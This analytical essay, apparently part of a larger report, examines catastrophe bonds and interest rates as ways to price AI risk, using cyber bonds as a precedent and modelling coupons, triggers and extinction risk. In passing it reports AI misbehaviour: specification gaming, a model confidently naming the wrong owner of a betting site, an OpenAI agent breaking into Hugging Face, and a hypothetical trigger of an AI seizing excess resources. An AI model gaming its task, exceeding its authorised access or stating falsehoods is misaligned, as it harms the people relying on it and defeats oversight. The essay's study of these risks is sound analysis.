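Bonds that cover cyberattacks are the nearest precedent for AI. Like AI risk, cyber risk is man-made and changes quickly, and one failure can hit thousands of companies at once. The insurer Beazley sold the first cyber bond privately in January 2023. Insurance Insider's *Beazley raises 45mn from first cyber cat bond* reports that the bond raised $45 million and pays out if total claims from an attack exceed $300 million. In November 2023 another insurer, AXIS, sold the first cyber bond in a format that large institutions can easily resell to one another. The terms below come from Artemis' *Long Walk Reinsurance Ltd. (Series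 2024-1)*, *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* and report on a bond from the insurer Chubb.

| Bond | Size | Investors start to lose when the sponsor's losses pass | Expected yearly loss | Spread | Spread ÷ expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXIS, November 2023 | $75 million | $510 million | 1.97% | 9.75% | 4.9 |
| Beazley, December 2025, Class A | $140 million | $1 billion | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
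| Beazley, December 2025, Class B | $100 million | $600 million | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| Beazley, December 2025, Class C | $60 million | $500 million | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |
| Chubb, late 2025 | $150 million | A limit on the year's total | 1.57% | 8.5% | 5.4 |

The three Beazley classes cover successive layers of loss from a single event. Class C covers 60% of the layer between $500 million and $600 million, and Class B covers 25% of the layer between $600 million and $1 billion. If one attack cost Beazley $800 million, Class C investors would lose all $60 million they invested, Class B investors would lose $50 million, half of their investment, and Class A investors would lose nothing.

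Cyber bonds are expensive cover, but their price has fallen. Artemis' *Cyber cat bond "innovation premium" largely eroded* reports that Beazley's bonds paid investors 10.71 times the expected loss on average in 2024 and 6.84 times in its latest deal. The average for all catastrophe bonds in the last quarter of 2025 was 2.44 times.

Investors bought these bonds despite the short loss history because modelling firms estimated the expected losses. Cyber insurers increasingly rely on loss models from a few vendors (Currat, Perry and Yong, *Cyber insurance unpacked*, 2026).

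The market for cyber catastrophe bonds is still small. Bonds in the main resellable format totalled $1.235 billion at the end of 2025, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best reported by Artemis. S&P thinks ordinary reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves, is too plentiful for the market to grow much yet (Willard, *Cyber ILS primed for future growth if traditional capacity constraints emerge*, 2026). Nobody had sold a new bond in that format in 2026 by early September (Evans, *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, 2026). Beazley returned to the market on 23 November, seeking at least $200 million (Evans, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*, 2026).

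Cyber bonds already carry some AI risk. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model can find software flaws on its own, which could help attackers as well as defenders. Willard reports in *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence* (2026) that the investment manager Man Group expects existing bonds to withstand disruption from Mythos because they pay only for very large losses from a single event. But if criminals used an AI model to cause that $800 million loss, Beazley's bond investors would pay $110 million of it. Beazley would have paid the coupons, and the model's developer would have paid nothing towards the cover.

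### AI Frontiers' catastrophe bond

AI Frontiers proposes that developers of the most advanced AI sponsor catastrophe bonds. They could do so voluntarily, to protect themselves against large damages claims. Regulators could also require a minimum amount of cover as a condition of a developer's licence, as they do for nuclear plants and offshore drilling.

Each developer would pay a base coupon plus a surcharge based on its score in the Catastrophic Risk Index, so a developer with a poor score would pay more for the same cover. A standards body or industry consortium would compile the index from the work of outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Developers would have to publish risk measures and accept outside audits. The surcharge would change with the score during the life of the bond, unlike the interest on fixed-rate debt.

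AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% of the collateral a year and a premium of four to six times that amount:

**coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%**

AI Frontiers' range is five to seven times the expected loss, about the same multiple as for cyber bonds. The two cyber bonds with expected losses closest to 2% paid 9.75% and 10.5%. The bottom of AI Frontiers' range looks too low, because investors would know much less about the chance of an AI catastrophe than about the chance of a cyber loss.

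AI Frontiers thinks a developer could plausibly pay about $10 million a year. Five developers would then pay $50 million a year, enough to cover a 10% coupon on $500 million of collateral or a 14% coupon on about $350 million. For comparison, Beazley alone had $670 million of cyber catastrophe bonds after its December 2025 deal, according to Reinsurance News. AI Frontiers thinks the AI market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, given legal requirements, wider participation and more confident investors.

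Its cost estimate does not set the size of the surcharge. If each of the five developers had $100 million of cover, at rates from 10% for the best score to 14% for the worst, the worst-scoring developer would pay $14 million a year, $4 million more than the best. If that developer then had an accident that caused $1 billion of damage, the bond would cover 10% of the cost.

### AI risk bonds

The AI risk bond, also proposed in 2026, is meant to cover misbehaviour by present-day systems. Examples include specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of its task but defeats the purpose, and confident false statements where accuracy matters. A Brazilian court ordered Google to pay about $4,000 in damages after its Gemini model wrongly named a man as the owner of a betting site. A single claim of that size is far too small for a bond, so the trigger would have to combine many such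 claims or cover more serious harm.

Investors' money sits in escrow, as in a catastrophe bond, and goes directly to victims if the trigger event happens. Each developer defines that event before the sale. Independent auditors then assess the system's expected impact, *μ*, and how widely its possible impacts vary, *s*. A lower *s* means more predictable behaviour.

The proposal's model treats the system's total impact as a random number, positive for benefit and negative for harm. Investors lose all their money if the impact is as bad as a threshold *τ*, or worse. If the possible impacts follow a logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve with fatter tails, the chance of a payout is:

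**p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((μ − τ) ÷ s))**

In a competitive market, the return settles where investors are indifferent between the bond and a safe investment:

**(1 − p) × (1 − e^(−a × R)) = 1 − e^(−a × r)**

Here *r* is what a dollar invested safely grows to, *R* is what a dollar in the bond grows to if there is no payout, and *a* measures how much investors dislike risk. The table uses invented values for the system and the trigger, with *a* = 1 and *r* = 1.04.

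| Case | μ | s | τ | Chance of payout | Extra return (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 2 | −7 | 1.8% | 341 |
| Better expected impact | 3 | 2 | −7 | 0.67% | 124 |
| More predictable system | 1 | 1.6 | −7 | 0.67% | 124 |
| Narrower trigger | 1 | 2 | −9 | 0.67% | 124 |
| More predictable, but worse on average | −1 | 1.6 | −7 | 2.3% | 440 |

The second and third rows show the proposal's intended incentives. A developer pays less if its system does more good on average or behaves more predictably.

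However, the fourth row shows that a developer can save just as much by narrowing the trigger, without changing its system. According to the proposal, investors would demand higher yields for weak definitions. They probably would if a definition were vague, because they couldn't tell when they might lose money. But investors benefit from a clear trigger that rarely applies, even though it is bad for victims. Someone else, such as a regulator, would have to set a minimum standard.

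The proposal also argues that disclosure lowers the yield because it makes a system's behaviour easier to predict. In the last row, though, the developer's disclosures also show the system is worse than investors had thought, and the yield rises.

Another weakness of expected impact as a measure of safety is that it rises when a system becomes more useful, even if its worst failures stay just as likely. In the model, an improvement in the average shifts every outcome, including the disasters, so a popular product could get a lower yield without becoming any safer.

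Auditors would also struggle to supply *μ* and *s*. Under the proposal, they would instead certify how rigorously a developer manages its risks, because they can't predict unpredictable behaviour. Investors would still have to turn that certificate into a probability, as lenders do with a safety grade.

### How the two designs differ from ordinary debt

| | Ordinary company bond | AI catastrophe bond | AI risk bond |
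|---|---|---|---|
| Use of investors' money | The company spends it | Stays in safe assets | Stays in escrow |
| Investors lose when | The company can't pay | A defined catastrophe happens | A system misbehaves in a way the developer defined |
| How safety affects the price | Lenders' judgement | A surcharge tied to an index | Investors' response to an audit |
| Main harms covered | None directly | Rare and extreme | Present-day misbehaviour |

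An ordinary spread combines accident risk with everything else that could stop a company repaying. Anthropic's junior lenders wanted more than 10% in October 2026, but outsiders can't tell how much of that, if any, was for accidents. A catastrophe bond largely isolates accident risk, because the collateral stays safe even if the developer's business fails. If an AI bond sold at 12% and investors wanted five to seven times the expected loss, that loss would be 1.7% to 2.4% a year.

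Lenders could use this figure, but they would still have to estimate how often a trigger event would bankrupt the developer. Suppose the trigger has a 2% chance of occurring each year and one trigger event in ten bankrupts the developer. The yearly chance of bankruptcy from a trigger event is then 0.2%, which adds 12 basis points to an ordinary spread if lenders recover 40%.

The coupon on these bonds is the price of insurance cover. Both proposals describe it as a cost of capital, but a developer can't use the money raised to buy chips or pay staff. A bad safety score would make a new data centre more expensive to finance only if ordinary lenders also took it into account.

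### Who would have to issue the bonds

Tomei and colleagues describe insurance, auditing, procurement standards and investors' due diligence as four ways markets can govern AI. They say catastrophe bonds for AI may emerge after incidents that affect society as a whole. They don't think markets can protect the public without regulation, but they argue all four methods would work better if developers disclosed their risks in a standard form.

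In the model, disclosure could push prices either way. Investors' normal aversion to risk is multiplied by e^(*k* × *I*), where *I* is how much investors don't know and *k* is how they react to not knowing. If *I* is 1 and *k* is 0.5, investors are 65% more risk-averse than they would be with full information. If *k* is −0.5, as it might be during a boom, they are 39% less risk-averse. In that case disclosure would raise the coupon towards a realistic level, which would give a developer a reason to avoid disclosing.

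A voluntary bond also has to be worth its cost to the developer, which could instead hold $100 million in reserve. If it borrowed the money at 10% and earned 4% on safe assets, the reserve would cost a net $6 million a year, plus an expected loss of $2 million. The total of $8 million is less than the $10 million to $14 million that a catastrophe bond would cost. A reserve would also give the developer a stronger reason to prevent an accident, since it would bear the loss itself.

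Developers with poor scores would have the least reason to volunteer, because they would pay the surcharge. The AI laws of California, New York and the EU don't require a bond. A government could require one through a licence or its own contracts for AI systems.

A compulsory bond would give investors considerable power. If nobody would buy a developer's bond at any price, the developer couldn't meet the conditions of its licence. The regulator would then have to shut the developer down, waive the rule or provide the cover itself.

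### Finding a trigger

Leung and colleagues say AI catastrophe bonds do not yet exist because there is no accepted, measurable trigger. They compared six ways to share the losses when one AI model's failure affects many businesses at once, and expect catastrophe bonds to appear fifth, followed only by a government backstop.

AI Frontiers considers three kinds of trigger. A court award would be accurate but slow. A measured event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow quick payment. A threshold for AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments about which developer was responsible, but careful developers would share the cost of a careless developer's failures.

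Most cyber bonds are triggered by the sponsor's own insurance claims. That works for an insurer, which records claims as part of its business, but an AI developer's losses would mostly come from lawsuits that could last for years. An industry-wide trigger needs someone to add up losses across the industry. An organisation called PCS does this for cyber events and, according to Artemis, has designated several as catastrophes, including the MOVEit and Change Healthcare attacks.

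The reinsurer Hannover Re has used a measured trigger in bonds that pay out if major cloud-computing services fail for long enough. The first bond was worth $13.75 million and the second $20 million (Insurance Business, *Parametrix issues second cat bond to cover aggregated cloud-outage events*). Parametrix, which designed the bonds, had records of more than 2,600 outages (Insurance Journal, *Hannover Re Renews Cloud Outage Catastrophe Bond, Structured by Parametrix*, 2025). A similar bond could cover outages at an AI provider, but outages are weak evidence of whether the provider's models are dangerous.

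Even a precisely worded bond can leave doubt about whether it covers an unexpected event. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. The broker Aon said the outage raised the question of whether cyber bonds covered accidents as well as attacks, according to Artemis. AI bonds would also need to define which causes they cover. If a criminal and an AI agent carried out an attack together, for example, the contract would have to specify whether that counted as the AI acting autonomously.

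### When the payout misses the loss

A bond with a measured trigger can pay out when there is little damage, or fail to pay out when there is a lot, which insurers call basis risk. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face could have set off a trigger for unauthorised access, even though it did no substantial harm. A terrorist who used a chatbot's advice to make a biological weapon might cause enormous harm without setting off the same trigger.

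Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a bond's trigger catches 80% of catastrophes but also has a 1% yearly chance of a false alarm. Investors then face a 2.6% chance of losing their money each year, and 38% of payouts are for false alarms. If the coupon is five times the expected loss, it rises from 10% with a perfect trigger to 13% with this one, even though victims of one catastrophe in five get nothing from the bond.

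AI Frontiers suggests combining triggers, so that a measured failure would move the money into escrow and a court would later decide whether to release it. This would prevent most false payouts, but victims would wait longer and investors would want compensation for having their money tied up. The combination would not help with catastrophes that the first trigger missed.

A high threshold is another way to avoid paying for minor events. Industry-wide insured losses from the CrowdStrike failure were between $400 million and $1.5 billion (Insurance Journal, *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says*, 2024). An insurer with a tenth of those losses would have paid at most $150 million, well below the $500 million at which Beazley's riskiest class now starts to pay. A Microsoft 365 outage in November 2026 probably cost insurers between $100 million and $1 billion,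 again too little to affect the bonds (Willard, *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments*, 2026). The drawback of a high threshold is that victims of a serious but smaller accident receive nothing.

### Whether investors could price and carry the risk

Developers' record so far is consistent with a yearly chance of catastrophe anywhere from almost nothing to about 10%. At 10%, a 10% coupon would only cover the expected loss. AI Frontiers argues that if the bonds didn't sell at plausible prices, that would be a warning that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could also mean that investors didn't know how to judge the risk, and outsiders couldn't tell which explanation was right.

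Cyber bonds suggest that investors will accept some of this uncertainty if the return is high enough. If AI investors wanted 10.71 times the expected loss, as investors in Beazley's cyber bonds did in 2024, the coupon would be about 21%. The five developers' $50 million a year would then pay the coupon on only $233 million of collateral, about half of AI Frontiers' upper estimate.

AI bonds would also lack one of the main attractions of catastrophe bonds, which is that they help investors spread their risks. An earthquake rarely causes share prices to fall around the world, but one AI incident could hit many companies and lower the prices of many assets. Pain (2024), in *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets*, found investors cautious about cyber bonds for the same reason.

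AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but that can be expensive. An investor with $10 million of AI bonds who bet against $5 million of Anthropic's shares at their low in late November 2026 would have lost over $3 million in about a week, as the shares rose by more than 60%. That loss is more than two years of the bonds' coupons at 14%.

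This may be a good time to issue AI catastrophe bonds. The extra return on catastrophe bonds fell in October 2026 to its lowest level since 2017 (Evans, *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*, 2026), which makes cover cheaper for sponsors and may encourage investors to look for risks that pay more.

### A surcharge too small to matter

Even if the bonds sold, the surcharge would be tiny compared with Anthropic's $900.9 billion of infrastructure commitments. The gap between the best and worst scores in the example is $4 million, which Anthropic takes in as revenue in about half an hour at its third-quarter pace. A developer that could gain even one extra day of sales by skipping a safety test would take in far more than it paid in surcharge.

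A larger market would help, but not enough. If the market reached $5 billion and five developers shared it equally, the gap would grow to $40 million a year. For a gap of $1 billion, each developer would need $25 billion of cover, or $125 billion for all five, which is almost twice the size of the catastrophe bond market.

The audits might influence developers more than the surcharge. AXA IM Alts' *More diverse ILS landscape not necessarily more diversified portfolios* points out that insurers can reduce man-made risks such as cyberattacks by auditing their customers and suggesting improvements. In a cyber bond, the insurer that does this also bears the losses below the bond's threshold, so it has a financial reason to be strict. If an AI developer sponsored its own bond, there would be no such insurer, and the inspections would be left to the index's auditors, who would lose nothing if they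 missed a danger.

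## Interest rates and the risk of human extinction

An AI catastrophe bond can compensate victims only if some people survive. Anthropic's prospectus warned of a danger to humanity as a whole. Lenders who believed the warning would still have no reason to charge one developer more than another for this risk, because extinction would end payments on every bond, including government bonds.

### Why the hazard cancels out of a spread

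Let *x* be the yearly chance of extinction. If humanity survives the year, the government repays in full, while a developer defaults with probability *p* and its lenders recover a share *R* of their money. Investors who want an average return of *r* from either bond will set the government's yield *G* and the developer's yield *D* so that:

**(1 + G) × (1 − x) = 1 + r = (1 + D) × (1 − x) × [1 − p(1 − R)]**

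Dividing by (1 − *x*) removes the extinction risk and leaves the expected loss from the spread formula:

**1 + G = (1 + D) × [1 − p(1 − R)], so D − G ≈ p(1 − R)**

The table shows the result when investors want 3%, the developer has a 0.5% yearly chance of ruin and lenders recover 40%.

| | No extinction risk | 1% yearly extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Government yield | 3.00% | 4.04% |
| Developer's yield | 3.31% | 4.35% |
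| Spread (basis points) | 31 | 31 |

The developer that creates the danger pays no more interest because of it than other borrowers do. Suppose a careless developer accounts for 0.9 percentage points of the 1% extinction risk and a careful one for the other 0.1. If the careless developer halved its share, its own yield, the careful developer's and the government's would all fall by about 0.45 percentage points. The careless developer would save about $270 million a year on $60 billion of new debt, but the careful one would save as much on the same borrowing without changing anything.

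The cancellation doesn't depend on how much investors dislike risk. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, show that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay out on the same date depends only on what investors expect in futures where money still matters. A spread could still widen if whatever made extinction more likely also made bankruptcy more likely in futures where humanity survives, but lenders would then be charging for the risk of bankruptcy.

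### What the general level of interest rates could show

Extinction risk can still raise all interest rates together, as the government's 4.04% in the example shows. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using this effect to find out whether investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They study real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, mainly through the yields on inflation-linked government bonds. In the simplest model, the real rate follows what economists call the Ramsey rule:

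**r = ρ + g ÷ σ**

Here *g* is the yearly growth of people's spending, σ measures how willing they are to shift spending from one year to another, and ρ measures how strongly they prefer money now to money later, partly because they may not be alive to spend it later. People who expect to be either far richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more interest.

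With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, the paper's benchmark for transformative AI that goes well, gives a real rate of 31%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to ρ and so to the interest rate.

Uncertainty about growth lowers the real interest rate, because people save more when they might end up poorer. If the standard deviation of growth is 20 percentage points and σ is 1, the real rate is 2 percentage points lower than it would be without that uncertainty. Growth might have no effect on the real rate if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours, or if new products kept extra money as valuable as before. Extinction risk would raise the rate even then.

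Chow and colleagues tested the link with growth by comparing ten-year real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years, using surveys from 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1. At that average, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise rates by about 15 points, though nobody has observed a change of that size. Changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in rate changes, so other influences matter much more in ordinary times.

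Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had no direct evidence on extinction, so they turned to studies of individual risk. A new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives and led them to save more. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Cold War surveys are less clear. In their original online post, they reported that people who feared nuclear war saved less, but their 2023 paper describes US studies that found the opposite.

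They concluded from market rates that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. They argued that either advanced AI was decades away or investors were badly wrong. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the 30-year rate at 2.75%. That was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but he thought it was still far too low for investors to be expecting growth of 30%. The latest version of the paper, from June 2026, also finds that real rates rise with expected growth, according to Andrews and Farboodi.

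This evidence is much stronger against explosive growth than against extinction. The median respondent to a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers put the chance that human-level AI would cause extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 10%. If investors expected a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years, the 30-year rate would be only about 35 basis points higher. Halperin estimates that long-term rates have risen by roughly ten times as much since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy and inflation. An extra 35 basis points would be very hard to detect in a rise that large.

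### How bond yields moved when new AI models came out

Researchers can exclude some of those other influences by studying how interest rates change around AI news. Andrews and Farboodi took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. They measured how US government bond yields moved from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after, then repeated the analysis with 15 days on either side. To test whether the movements could be due to chance, they reran the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years.

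Yields fell, by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier after 17 of the releases and later after 13. The table gives the probability of seeing yield changes at least as large as those observed if releases had no effect, adjusted for the number of bonds tested.

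| Releases | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| 17 that brought forecasts closer | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | 97.6% | 74.4% |

The fall therefore came mainly around releases that suggested faster progress. A second test, which kept the release dates fixed and shifted the bond data in time, gave weaker results for the longer period.

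Under the Ramsey rule, lower yields mean investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. In a simple model, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered investors' expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.93 points, which is hard to believe because the 30-year real rate was 1.6% shortly after the first release. Andrews and Farboodi also find the sizes surprising and consider other explanations.

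The cancellation argument implies that ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds due on the same date would have risen in price by the same proportion if only the chance of an extreme outcome had changed. At longer maturities, the ordinary bonds rose more, so something else must have changed too, perhaps expected inflation.

AI could also lower interest rates while speeding up growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The gains go mainly to people who own risky assets. Those who hold safe bonds may expect their wages to lose value, so they save more.

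Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth would make US government debt safer, because tax revenue would rise much more than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth would lower yields by about 70 basis points if investors fully allowed for it. AI news would then change Treasury yields, the benchmark for every spread. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insuring US government debt against default.

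They also found that corporate bond spreads widened after releases that pushed forecasts back and narrowed slightly after the others, though the narrowing could be chance. Investors seem to have considered slow AI progress the bigger credit risk for companies.

Later studies support the fall in yields but make it harder to interpret. According to Andrews and Farboodi, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) gives four estimates of the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. These estimates fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points in the three-day periods around 26 AI releases. But the natural rate has risen by about a percentage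 point since 2020, so AI releases can't explain the rise.

### Would investors price extinction at all?

Interest rates can reveal investors' beliefs about extinction only if investors have thought about it. The reaction to new AI models suggests that investors think about AI, but perhaps only about its effects on growth and jobs. Technology companies act as if they expect a great deal from AI. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Chow and colleagues accept that bond investors may be wrong, but estimate that correcting the mistake would be worth at least $1 trillion in the US government bond market alone.

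Investors would find it harder to profit from correctly predicting extinction than from correctly predicting growth, because nobody could spend the winnings after extinction. An investor could profit earlier if others became worried too. If the real rate rose from 2.75% to 5.75%, the price of a 30-year inflation-linked bond that pays no coupons would fall by about 58%, and anyone who had bet against it would gain. But the investor would have to predict what other investors will think, and would earn nothing from the bet if the danger stayed hidden until the end.

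A pessimist could also borrow money and spend it now. A loan of $100,000 at a real rate of 2.75% grows to about $226,000 after 30 years, but the borrower never has to repay it if humanity goes extinct before the loan is due. Lenders limit how much people can borrow without security, and fund managers can't spend their clients' money on themselves, so such borrowing is probably too small to move the bond market much.

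Even a sharp rise in interest rates would not show whether investors expected prosperity or extinction. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use rates to measure safety, though not for Chow and colleagues, who only want to know when transformative AI will arrive.

Share prices may not help distinguish faster growth from extinction risk either. Suppose a company's dividends grow with the economy, ρ is 1%, σ is 0.5 and growth is 1%. The interest rate is then 3%, which is 2 points above growth, so the share is worth 50 times next year's dividend (1 ÷ 0.02). An extra point of growth raises the interest rate to 5%, while a 1% yearly extinction risk instead raises it to 4%. In both cases, the gap between the interest rate and growth widens to 3 points and the share price falls by a third.

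### Catastrophes that markets survive

An AI-assisted pandemic could kill millions of people without stopping governments from paying their debts. Chow and colleagues treat such disasters separately from extinction. Extinction makes the return on both shares and bonds −100%, while a survivable disaster hurts risky investments more than safe ones.

Investors demand compensation beyond the expected loss for holding an investment that would fail in a general collapse, because they would lose the money when they needed it most. In the model that Andrews and Farboodi use, an extra dollar is worth more when people are spending less. At the level of risk aversion they assume, halving everyone's spending makes an extra dollar worth four times as much. A bond's price is the average of its possible payments, with each payment weighted by the value of a dollar at the time.

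Suppose a developer's bond and a government bond would both yield 3% if there were no danger. Suppose also that each year there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that would leave the developer's lenders with nothing, while the government would still pay in full. The expected loss on the developer's bond is 50 basis points a year.

| Fall in people's spending | Value of an extra dollar | Government yield | Developer's yield | Spread (basis points) |
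|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 3.00% | 3.52% | 52 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 2.88% | 3.52% | 64 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 2.47% | 3.52% | 105 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 1.48% | 3.52% | 204 |

In the worst case, the spread is about four times the expected loss. It widens because investors accept a lower return on a bond that will still pay in a disaster, while the developer's yield stays the same.

The fall in government yields makes the general level of interest rates even harder to interpret. If a 1% yearly chance of extinction is added to the worst case in the table, the government yield is about 2.5%, which is lower than with no danger. Low rates therefore don't prove that investors feel safe. Andrews and Farboodi mention that yields may have fallen after AI releases because investors became more afraid of a survivable disaster. They found little role for uncertainty in their model, but they assumed a bell curve,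 which gives rare disasters very little weight.

A careful developer whose bonds would keep paying through the worst case could borrow at 1.48%, about two percentage points less than the careless one. It would get that rate only if lenders expected it to survive a catastrophe caused by a rival. If they expected governments to shut down the whole industry afterwards, or customers to be unable to afford AI, they would expect to lose their money too, and would demand the same extra 204 basis points as other developers' lenders.
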